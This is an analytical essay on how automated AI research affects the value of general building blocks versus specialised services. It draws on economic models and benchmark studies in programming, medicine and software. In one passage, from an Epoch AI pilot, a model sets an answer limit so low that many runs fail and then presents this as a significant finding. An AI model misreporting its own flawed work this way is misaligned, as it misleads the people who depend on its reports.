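If φ is 1, about 29% of researchers should work on building blocks, even though consumers never buy them. If automation makes discoveries useful to other researchers ten times as quickly, φ falls to 0.1 and the share rises to 62.5%. This is a good argument that automated research raises the return on general blocks relative to services. It doesn't depend on r being close to 1, but it requires knowledge to spread faster, which won't happen if developers keep their discoveries secret.

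Liu and Ma also estimated the real network from the citations in more than 36 million patents. Medical science, computing and semiconductors were among the most central fields. To test whether citations reflect real help, they used changes in tax rules that made research cheaper in some fields. More invention in one field led to more in the fields that cited it, but not in the fields it cited. They estimate that dividing American research among fields in the best way would be worth as much as a permanent rise in consumption of about 8%. Semiconductors were among the fields that got too little research, as the theory of general-purpose technologies predicts.

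AI methods spread largely through papers and shared code, so patents may be a poor guide to which AI research is most central. Liu and Ma's basic model also rules out explosive growth, so we can't use it to decide what to do if the loop accelerates.

A country that gets much of its knowledge from abroad has less reason to do its own research in central fields, and companies face a similar choice. The Abu Dhabi team behind K2-Horizon, for example, could copy the dimensions of three of its models from Qwen3 and use the Transformer without paying to develop either. When good building blocks are easier to borrow, each company has more reason to work on its own services and leave general research to others.

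### Faster research also means faster replacement

A company that owns a building block earns money from it only until customers move to something better. Suppose a block earns 100 at the end of each year, and there is then a chance h that a better one takes all its customers. At an interest rate i, the block is worth

$$V = \frac{100}{i+h}$$

With 10% interest and a 10% yearly chance of replacement, the block is worth 500. If the chance of replacement rises to 90%, it is worth 100. It would have to earn five times as much each year to make up for the shorter life.

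Leading AI models already seem closer to the second case. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months. If a model's income disappeared at the same rate, its chance of being replaced each year would be 50% to 75%, and our block would be worth about 118 to 167. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's blog post, puts the average time at the top at only 41 days.

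However, a company whose model loses first place can keep most of its customers for a while. PitchBook points out that Anthropic's coding tool is built into its customers' software testing and compliance procedures, so changing the underlying model wouldn't easily dislodge it. The difficulty of switching protects the company's income, but much of that protection comes from the service rather than the base model. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* found that running GPT-5 was profitable before counting research costs, but notes that a model may not last long enough to earn back its development cost.

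When a new building block replaces an old one, society loses less than the old block's owner does. If the new block builds on the old one, people still benefit from the original discovery after its owner stops earning anything from it. But if a rival would have found the new block without the old one, the old block only benefited people until the new one arrived.

Fast replacement also weakens the case for the loop multiplier, because a better way to run experiments gets most of that multiplier only if it keeps its advantage for years. If researchers would have invented something at least as good within six months, the method has in effect saved a few days of research, and its effect then fades as it would for any one-time improvement.

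### What happens when blocks are plentiful

Automated research can also produce so many good blocks that one more adds little, most obviously when users can choose only one. Suppose the best available optimizer cuts training compute from 100 units to 80, and an AI system finds another that cuts it from 100 to 79. The new optimizer saves 21% for a developer who has neither, but only 1.25% for one who already has the first. Blocks that do different jobs can be used together, so their savings can still multiply.

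A shortage of another input, such as suitable data, can make all algorithmic improvements less valuable. Suppose output depends equally on the quality of algorithms and on that other input, and the two are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. When both are at the same level, 1% better algorithms raise output by 0.5%. If algorithms become 100 times better and the other input doesn't change, another 1% improvement in algorithms raises output by only about 0.01%, while a 1% improvement in the other input would raise it by about 0.99%.

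Davidson and colleagues call the same effect for AI labour "endogenous dampening", and automating new tasks fast enough can offset it. For building blocks, the equivalent would be research that keeps removing the shortage, for example by finding ways to train on less data.

Having many good building blocks can benefit users enormously, even if one more would add very little. But this abundance limits what an owner can charge, because customers won't pay much more than the value a block adds over the best free alternative. China's leading developers, which release many of the best open-weight models, may be an example. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, six leading Chinese companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although other differences between the markets could explain much of that gap.

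### When the ability to make blocks gains value

A developer can do well even if none of its blocks earns money for long, provided it can keep making new ones. Suppose two developers compete, and whichever has the better block earns 100 a year. Each is equally likely to make the next better one. At 10% interest, the two businesses are together worth 1,000 before research costs. The sooner someone replaces the current block, the less of that value comes from it.

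| | 10% yearly chance of replacement | 90% yearly chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with the current block | 750 | 550 |
| Developer without it | 250 | 450 |
| Extra value from owning the current block | 500 | 100 |

The developer without a block may wait many years to take the lead when replacement is rare, but will probably take it soon when replacement is common. More frequent replacement therefore raises the value of its ability to do research from 250 to 450, even though the block it hopes to make is worth less.

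This works only if few others have the same ability. If 20 developers are equally capable and the current block has a 90% chance of being replaced, the ability is worth just 45 to each developer who doesn't have that block. Research costs come out of that 45, and competitors have a reason to keep spending until little profit is left. If automated research lets any small company make first-rate blocks, both the blocks and the ability to make them could become cheap.

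So far, the cost of compute has kept the number of leading developers small. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's business plan centers on closing the research loop, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't close it. A company with this plan values a new model for the research it can do as well as for what customers will pay to use it.

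A developer may get value from a model it never sells. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Such a model can speed up the company's own research without earning revenue directly. But other developers can't build on it, so it doesn't provide most of the benefit that general-purpose technologies bring to their users.

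Shah's claim that general building blocks are worth building is therefore strongest for total benefit, as long as many services can adopt the blocks before something better arrives. The claim is weaker for relative returns. General blocks become more valuable relative to services if knowledge spreads faster or if the blocks make research lastingly more productive, but a company's advantage also depends on how much of the benefit it can keep. The claim is probably false for what the owner of a single block can charge, unless switching costs or secrecy protect the block, or the feedback loop raises its yearly income faster than it shortens its useful life. In the replacement example, yearly income would have to rise fivefold just to break even.

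## Would cheap AI development favour specialised systems instead?

Cheap AI development would probably lead to many more specialised systems, but developers would probably still base most of them on general building blocks. That could change if automation made it much cheaper to train a system from scratch without making shared models cheaper too. In tests from 2025 and 2026, specialised training usually improved a general model, though often by less than switching to a newer or larger general model would have.

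### Drexler's case for focused systems

Drexler starts from the services people want from AI systems, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. Each service breaks down into tasks. Some tasks, such as applying knowledge of physics, come up in many services, while others come up in only a few. No single service needs every ability, so he sees little reason to put them all in one system. Customers collectively need a way to add new abilities when somebody asks for them.

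Automated development would provide this. Shah's summary of Drexler's report describes making a new service either by training a new system or by combining existing ones. It compares focused systems to vehicles. A racing car is built for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, and nobody builds a "generally capable vehicle" to do both.

This argument doesn't require developers to start from scratch each time, since Drexler expected them to reuse generic components. So a world full of focused services could still depend heavily on general building blocks. Those building blocks would lose value if automation made it worthwhile to train a separate model for every task, but that is a stronger claim.

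### Replies from Shah, Ngo and Barnett

Shah replied that a single system trained end to end, on whole problems, would eventually outperform a collection of services, though he expected the services to come first because they need less compute. In his summary of Drexler's report, he points out that end-to-end training had already overtaken other approaches in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. This is good evidence against hand-designed stages but weaker evidence for one system that does everything, since Google Translate's networks are also trained end to end and still only translate.

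Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued more broadly in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many tasks are hard to divide. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing. It's hard to see how a service for understanding ideas could pass that impression to a separate service for writing essays. Ngo accepts that an AI system may contain distinct parts, but he expects training to find better parts than people could specify.

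Ngo also argues that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If different AI services need similar faculties, building those faculties once would be more efficient. But this supports a shared building block at least as well as it supports a task-general system. For example, legal and medical services both need to understand long documents, so their developers could start from the same base model and then specialise it.

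In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler's report had missed this possibility. The report came out just before pretrained base models, which Barnett called foundation models, became the usual starting point. Barnett read the report as broadly describing a world where developers train a new model for each task, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. Training from scratch each time is affordable for small models but extremely wasteful for large ones.

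Barnett gave a hypothetical example in which automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while building one general model costs $999 billion and adapting it costs another $1 billion per task. Automating ten tasks then costs $10 trillion with separate systems and about $1 trillion with the general model. He still expected some specialisation, because general models cost more to run. A translation company might compress its adapted model as far as it could, whereas an AI system running a whole company might need the most general model available.

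Drexler revisited his report the same year. He granted that the breadth of language models significantly weakened, but did not refute, his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also thought that general abilities make specialisation easier, and pointed out that developers still adapt general models to particular tasks because it makes them perform better, cost less and behave more reliably.

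After this update, Drexler and Barnett largely agree that focused services will share a general base. Shah's and Ngo's arguments don't settle how much specialisation adds, which depends on costs and on how well specialised systems perform.

### How many services make sharing worthwhile?

Suppose a shared block costs F to build and a to adapt to each service, while a separate system for one service costs s. For n services, sharing costs F + an and building separately costs sn. Sharing is cheaper if

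$$n > \frac{F}{s-a}$$

The table shows some invented costs in millions of dollars.

| | Shared block (F) | Adapting it (a) | Separate system (s) | Services needed for sharing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 53 |
| Automation cuts only the cost of each service | 100 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 667 |
| Automation also cuts the cost of the shared block | 10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 67 |

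The result depends on which cost falls fastest. If all three fell by the same factor, the break-even number wouldn't change. In the last row, the cost of the shared block falls by a factor of 10 and the saving per service (s − a) falls by a factor of about 13, so the break-even number rises only slightly. In Barnett's example, the two approaches cost the same for one task, and sharing is cheaper from the second task onwards.

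Cheap separate systems can reduce the block owner's income even when sharing still costs less overall. A service's developer would pay at most s − a for access to the block, which is $1.9 million in the first row and $150,000 in the other two. With 1,000 services, the owner's maximum income falls from $1.9 billion to $150 million. If the block is a free open-weight model, somebody else has already paid F, so a developer saves money by adapting it even for a single service.

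Adapting a model is probably already getting cheaper, since agents can do this kind of work on PostTrainBench. The cost of building a separate system may fall more slowly, because agents can replace much of the labour, but training a large model from scratch also takes a lot of compute and data. A more efficient training method would make both separate systems and the shared block cheaper. Costs that both approaches share, such as testing a medical product on patients, don't affect which one is cheaper.

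The formula leaves out the cost of running the finished system, which can matter more than the cost of building it. Google's MedGemma models are medical versions of its general Gemma 3 models. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, report that the smallest MedGemma had 1/500 the computing cost of the most expensive general model they compared it with.

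Suppose a large shared model costs one cent per request and a small separate one costs 500 times less. Over 10 million requests, the shared model costs almost $100,000 more to run. This uses up about two thirds of the $150,000 saving per service, so in the table's second row the break-even number rises from 667 to about 2,000. Above about 15 million requests per service, sharing never breaks even.

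Developers can often avoid this choice by adapting a small general model, as Google did to make MedGemma. They can also have a large model write training examples for a small one. A service built either way can be cheap to run and still depend on general building blocks.

### General and specialised models in programming contests

The calculation also depends on both approaches working equally well. Programming contests are a good test of this, because the scoring is objective and developers have worked hard on specialised systems. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students attempt six problems worth 600 points in total, with up to 50 submissions per problem.

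OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised system, o1-ioi, with the general reasoning model o3. OpenAI made o1-ioi by training its general model o1 further on programming and designing a strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics. The system generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped programs that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted the most promising programs. It scored 213 points at the 2024 contest. Random submissions would have averaged 156, so the strategy added 57 points.

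On the same problems, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It wrote about 1,000 solutions per problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 that had used the most compute. During training, o3 had learned to check its solutions by writing a slower, simpler program and comparing the outputs. General training had therefore produced part of what people had designed by hand for o1-ioi.

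This supports Shah's expectation, but o3 was a later model with more reinforcement learning and newer training data. Specialisation had helped the older generation a lot. On Codeforces, a contest website with chess-style ratings, o1 was rated 1,673 and the specialised o1-ioi 2,214. The next general model, o3, reached 2,724. The comparison shows that a specialised system can quickly become outdated, but it doesn't show whether a specialised version of o3 would have done better still.

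Later results suggest that specialising a newer model still helps. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems with a general open-weight model and a designed selection strategy. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues also specialised the models.

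Their smaller model began at 130 points on the 2025 problems. Training on worked solutions raised this to 280, and reinforcement learning added another 11. The team then let the model submit ten programs at a time and use the scores to improve its next attempts. After five rounds it had 468 points, enough for a gold medal.

For the 2026 contest, Ficek and colleagues prepared a version of a larger model and ran it live, with the same time, internet and submission limits as the students. It scored 535.4, while the best student scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, and the organisers didn't supervise it.

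This is a strong result for specialisation, but it depended on general models. Both specialised models started from general Nemotron models, and a general model from DeepSeek wrote the worked solutions. Some general models also still scored higher when each model had only one attempt per problem. On the 2025 contest, the general model GLM-5.2 got 66.0% of the points this way, compared with 50.7% for the larger specialised model.

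Specialised training raised the smaller Nemotron model's single-attempt score from 21.7% to 48.5% and the larger one's from 45.5% to 50.7%. The smaller model received far more training but still finished behind, so a better general base can reduce how much adaptation a service needs. But the specialised smaller model beat the unspecialised larger one while using about one eighteenth as many parameters at a time, which is a good trade if running costs matter.

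### What medical training adds to a general model

Medicine offers comparisons closer to ordinary services. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a collection of medical benchmarks and scored each model by how well it did against the others. On the questions with checkable answers, medical training raised Gemma 3's score from 0.321 to 0.378 for the 4-billion-parameter version and from 0.461 to 0.502 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

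So specialisation helped at both sizes, but moving from the small general model to the large one raised the score by 0.140, more than twice as much as giving the small one medical training. The best general model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 0.663.

New general models can also catch up with older medical ones, as o3 did in programming. Baichuan-M2, a medical model based on the older general model Qwen2.5, scored 0.552. Its base scored 0.500, and the newer general model Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 0.559, though Baichuan-M2 was still clearly better at open-ended questions. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that medical training improved two models by about 17% and 20% over their bases, but a general Qwen3 model with no medical training had the highest average.

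The benefit of medical training seems to shrink as models grow. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the small MedGemma diagnosed patients better than the small Gemma 3 in most medical specialties. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma had no advantage in kidney medicine, neurology or radiology.

Specialised training can even make a model worse in its own field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a medical version of Llama 3.1 understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it.

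Giving a general model the right documents can sometimes replace training at lower cost. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to draw an overall conclusion from several medical studies. The medically trained MedGemma did better than Gemma when both relied on memory, but not significantly better when both could read source material. But in tests of small models, *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) found that medical training raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, while adding retrieved passages brought no significant gain. The tasks may explain the difference, since the right studies contain most of what a summary needs, whereas a retrieved passage may not help a small model answer an exam question.

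Specialisation helps most when general models have seen little of the relevant data. Sellergren and colleagues tested models on grading eye disease from photographs of the retina. The larger MedGemma got 75.3% right, compared with 20.3% for the Gemma model it was built from and 27.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. MedGemma had an advantage because it had trained on images from the same source. On photographs of skin conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.0% and MedGemma 71.7%.

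MedGemma is itself a building block, though a specialised one. Sellergren and colleagues adapted both MedGemma and Gemma 3 to new medical tasks, and MedGemma's advantage was especially large when they used only a tenth of the available training data. The break-even calculation therefore applies both to the general base model, which is worth its cost if enough fields share it, and to the medical version, which needs enough medical services to share it.

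### Small models and finished products

A small specialised model can be good enough even when a large general one is better. In *PsychiatryBench*, a test of psychiatric knowledge and reasoning, the specialised model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. The gap was larger on open-ended work such as writing treatment plans, where MedGemma scored 81.7% and the general model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%. A clinic that only needs to classify disorders might choose the cheaper model.

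Narrower tasks can need even smaller models. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model called MacBERT, with only 0.1 billion parameters, that sorted patients' requests better than a general model and a medical model, each many times larger. Only MacBERT had trained on the hospital's own records, which gave it an advantage. But hospitals do have such records, and an agent could soon produce a model like this cheaply for each of them. MacBERT was also already a pretrained language model before it was trained on the hospital's data.

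Comparisons of finished products are harder to interpret, because a product includes much more than its model. OpenEvidence is a tool that answers doctors' questions using medical literature. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 doctors compare its answers blind with those of three general models. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost.

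The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company ran the survey. OpenEvidence's lead fell to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a benchmark made by OpenAI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports on an earlier study from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, in which general models beat OpenEvidence. That study included 100 real questions from doctors, which Feng and colleagues say came from users of a version of ChatGPT.

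So each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. Doctors may bring different questions to each. One doctor told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for its users, and don't conclude that general models can't do the same job. If they are right, a company could get much of the benefit by building a better product around a general model.

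### Specialised systems that don't start from a general model

Protein and weather models are closer to the picture Barnett criticised, in which each task has its own model. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 contest, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Google DeepMind also built GraphCast, a weather forecasting model trained on about four decades of past conditions. In 2023, it beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures tested.

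Neither system started from a language model, and it isn't obvious that one would have helped. Training on text does little to help predict the position of every atom in a protein or the air pressure at every point on a map. Both fields also had large collections of suitable data, reliable ways to check predictions, and results valuable enough to justify a separate system.

These systems still used general methods. AlphaFold relies heavily on attention, as language models do, and GraphCast uses a type of neural network that researchers have applied to many other problems. A specialised system can therefore work without a general base model and still depend on general building blocks.

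| How developers make the specialised system | Example | General blocks it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a general model | NVIDIA's contest models | base model and training methods |
| Adapt a specialised block | a chest X-ray tool based on MedGemma | the same, through Gemma 3 |
| Train a new model | AlphaFold, GraphCast | methods and low-level code |

More systems of the first two kinds would increase the number of services that share a base model. More of the last kind would reduce demand for base models but leave plenty of demand for general methods and fast code. Shah's claim about building blocks covers methods and code as well as base models, so it could be true even if cheap development were bad for companies that sell base models.

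Most services may lack the data to train a specialised model like AlphaFold. An agent that could train a new model in an afternoon would still need suitable data, and few tasks have decades of careful measurements. A hospital with a few thousand labelled scans would probably do better to start from a model already trained on millions of other images. If AI systems learned to generate good training data for narrow tasks, or to learn well from very few examples, many more services could realistically train separate models.

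## Do better building blocks improve every service, and who gains?

A better base model improves many of the services built on it, but some hardly change, and some get worse until their developers adjust them. Services that don't use the model, such as AlphaFold, gain nothing directly. On ordinary tasks, customers probably keep most of the gain, because cheap open-weight models catch up within months. Frontier developers keep more of it on the hardest tasks, and only they can use the models they don't release.

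### Swapping in a newer model

The cleanest way to test whether better base models improve every service is to replace a service's base model and keep everything else the same. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) does this for a service that judges search results. The model grades a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3, and the researchers compare its grades with those of human assessors.

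They used two methods. One asks the model to grade a passage's relevance directly. The other gives the model questions that a relevant passage should answer, and bases the grade on how well the passage answers them. They kept the instructions the same when they switched to newer models. The table shows how often the model's grade exactly matched the human one on the 2019 test set.

| Change of model | Direct grading | Question-based grading |
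|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 to 3.5 | 45.1% to 54.1% | 44.6% to 52.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 to 3.8 | 47.6% to 46.7% | 52.2% to 52.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4 Mini | 55.8% to 35.1% | 39.0% to 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Llama 2-7B to Llama 3.1-8B | 22.0% to 35.9% | 7.6% to 31.1% |

The same change of model can improve one service and harm another, as the GPT row shows. Yu and colleagues found that some of the newer models applied the grading criteria too strictly or gave one aspect of a passage too much weight, so the losses don't mean that the newer models are less capable overall. Rewriting the instructions might fix much of this. The study shows that a new model doesn't automatically improve every service, but it covers only one kind of task and mostly small, cheap models, so it doesn't show how often a new model makes a service worse.

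A service can also get better on average while some of its answers get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip". If the old model is right in a share a of cases, the new one loses a share n of those, and it fixes a share f of the old mistakes, then

$$\text{new accuracy} = a(1-n) + (1-a)f$$

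Suppose the old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new one corrects 100 of the 200 wrong answers but gets 40 questions wrong that the old one got right. Its total rises to 860, but customers can no longer rely on those 40 answers. This is clearly an improvement for a service that suggests films, while a service that checks drug doses might have to retest everything before switching.

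### The cost of changing models

Services can't always avoid these changes by keeping the old model, because providers eventually withdraw it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that this has happened roughly every 12 months and affects every product built on the withdrawn model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that adapting the instructions to a new model first took the company Tursio a couple of months, and later a couple of weeks with a more structured process. Two weeks of work per model change takes up about 4% of a year if the model changes annually, but about 15% if it changes every three months. Faster AI research could therefore create more work for services that need to keep up, unless AI agents take over that work.

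Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how developers of open-source applications on GitHub replaced models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. The typical application that only sent instructions to a model needed six new lines of code. The typical one with a fine-tuned model needed 693, because its fine-tuning no longer worked with the new base model. Only 62 applications were in the fine-tuned group, but it makes sense that specialising a base model would make it harder to benefit from the next one.

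An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the old model's shutdown date, so many developers seem to have upgraded because they had to. Only 4.5% of the relevant messages mentioned a set of tests, so many of these developers probably couldn't tell whether the new model improved their application. Public code includes many hobby projects, and companies with paying customers may be more careful.

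### From more code to more software

Software development shows how much of a gain can disappear between the model and the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. The average active developer made 44.3 in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

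AI use explains at least a 1.5-fold rise in code changes. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at the same time, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. The extra changes weren't trivial, since the typical pull request got larger and the company didn't undo a bigger share of the changes.

But the number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold, while the total number of pull requests tripled. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, though their measures could miss problems that take longer to appear.

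The gain also depended on the age of the code. After adopting AI, developers made 44% more changes in projects started since 2022, but only 12% more in older projects, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the world's important software is old, so this difference could matter a lot.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the gain from writing code to releasing software, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. With all three generations of AI coding tools, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180% more sets of changes. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more finished versions of software.

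Each step needs human work as well as the output of the previous step. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, so extra code is a very poor replacement for human effort. In a simplified one-step case, we can reuse the earlier formula for research effort, replacing compute and labour with code and human effort, weighted equally. If human effort stays at 1 and code rises from 1 to 2.8, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Once code reaches 2.8, a model that writes even more of it is almost worthless, while one that can take over some of the human work could be worth a great deal.

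Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may not be very good, or people may not have found them yet. The 30% figure may understate the eventual gain, because the study leaves out software that companies write for themselves and because code written today may not ship for weeks or months (Quartz, 2026).

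The two studies disagree about how much the newer models contributed. At He's company, AI users didn't clearly gain more than non-users after any of three Claude releases, but the comparison is weak because only 36 developers were working without AI by the last release. Demirer and colleagues studied people who started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, within three weeks of its launch. Its effect on their output was steady under two earlier versions of Claude Opus and rose sharply when Opus 4.5 arrived. Early users of a 2022 tool whose model hadn't changed showed no such rise. This is close to a test of changing only the model, although Anthropic was also improving Claude Code. It is probably the better evidence, and it suggests that better models help some services a lot.

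### When a better answer still isn't good enough

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of their outputs if an employee had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing.

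*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. If the October and November tasks were comparable, Anthropic's new model was much better at this work than its predecessor, while OpenAI's was no better than its own. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee an equal gain for a particular organisation.

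Even if these scores rise a lot, people may save little time while they still have to find and fix the mistakes. The savings can come quite suddenly when a model starts getting a task right most of the time. For example, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that task in their daily work.

The Remote Labor Index counts only work that has passed this point. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture and video animation, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, though the best agent still fails on about five projects out of six. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the rise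 isn't due to the models alone.

When people work with a model, they can benefit from smaller improvements. In the experiment reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did professional tasks with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. Merali attributes 44% of the gains to better algorithms and the rest to more compute.

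Better algorithms therefore saved about 3.5% a year. If AI research doubled this contribution and compute kept growing as before, the total saving would rise from 8% to about 11.5% a year, a valuable gain but much less than a doubling. The savings were smaller when models had to use tools, though agents have improved a lot since the experiment.

### What absorbs the gain in other services

Human review limits the gains in software, but other services have limits that a better model affects even less. Suppose a drug company needs ten years to bring a medicine to patients, and a better model shortens the search for a promising molecule by a month. The company saves less than 1% of that time, because regulators still require long trials. The model would be worth far more if it chose molecules more likely to pass those trials.

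Physical work also limits how much a better model can improve a service. A model that diagnoses a leak from a photograph might save a plumber ten minutes of a two-hour visit, but the plumber still has to drive there and replace the pipe.

In other services, the model lacks the information it needs. Suppose a bank makes 100 bad loans, 20 because its model misread a document and 80 because the applicants had debts that didn't appear in any record. A model that read every document perfectly would prevent only those 20. To do better, the bank would need new data, which may be expensive or illegal to collect.

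Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures that only a quarter of American businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. A better base model can't directly help a business that doesn't use AI, though it may help that business's suppliers.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 37% of surveyed companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This is some evidence against large, widespread gains for companies that use AI. But the share would also stay flat if the effect grew tenfold at the companies that already had one. Gains that go to customers may also not show up in profit. If every translation company adopts the same better model, competition may force them all to cut prices, and their profits may not rise.

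Neither survey can show what a better model did for a particular service, because companies changed their models, staff and working methods at the same time. The Census figure also counts a corner shop and a large bank as one business each and doesn't show how much either uses AI.

### Falling prices and open-weight models

Customers gain most clearly from the falling price of a given level of performance. Stanford's 2025 AI Index estimated that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The newest models can get cheaper too. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, considerably less than Fable 5.1, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

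A service provider that is satisfied with last year's quality can keep these savings or pass them on to its users. But many customers respond by switching to better models and using them more. At He's company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. $856 is still small compared with an engineer's salary, so the company may have gained much more than it spent. The model's developer also gained, because it sold much more.

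Open-weight models limit how much a frontier developer can charge. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

The lag doesn't seem to be shrinking steadily. Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and several later open-weight models were two to six months behind at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The lag grows daily between releases.

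To see what a lag means for users, we have to know how fast models are improving:

$$\text{capability ratio} = 2^{\,\text{lag}/\text{doubling time}}$$

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by about 4.4 months on METR's time horizons, and that the time horizons of closed models double every 5.5 months. Closed models' time horizons are therefore about 1.74 times as long, so when closed models can do 12-hour tasks, open-weight models can do tasks of about seven hours. If using AI in research halved the doubling time and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 3. Users of open-weight models would then be further behind, even though those models were improving faster than before. However, the developers of open-weight models can also use AI in their research. Mozilla estimates that the time horizons of open-weight models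 have been doubling every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued.

How much this gap matters depends on the task. Suppose a good answer to a customer's question is worth $1, and a closed model gives one 98% of the time while an open-weight model does so 96% of the time. The closed model is worth only two cents more per answer, so its owner can't charge much more than it costs to run the open-weight model. But if the closed model can finish a difficult engineering project worth $100,000 and the open-weight model can't, the closed model's owner could charge a lot, unless another company had an equally good model.

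Many services appear to be closer to the first case. Mowshowitz finds that Fable 5.2 isn't noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes but is much better for long or difficult tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks.

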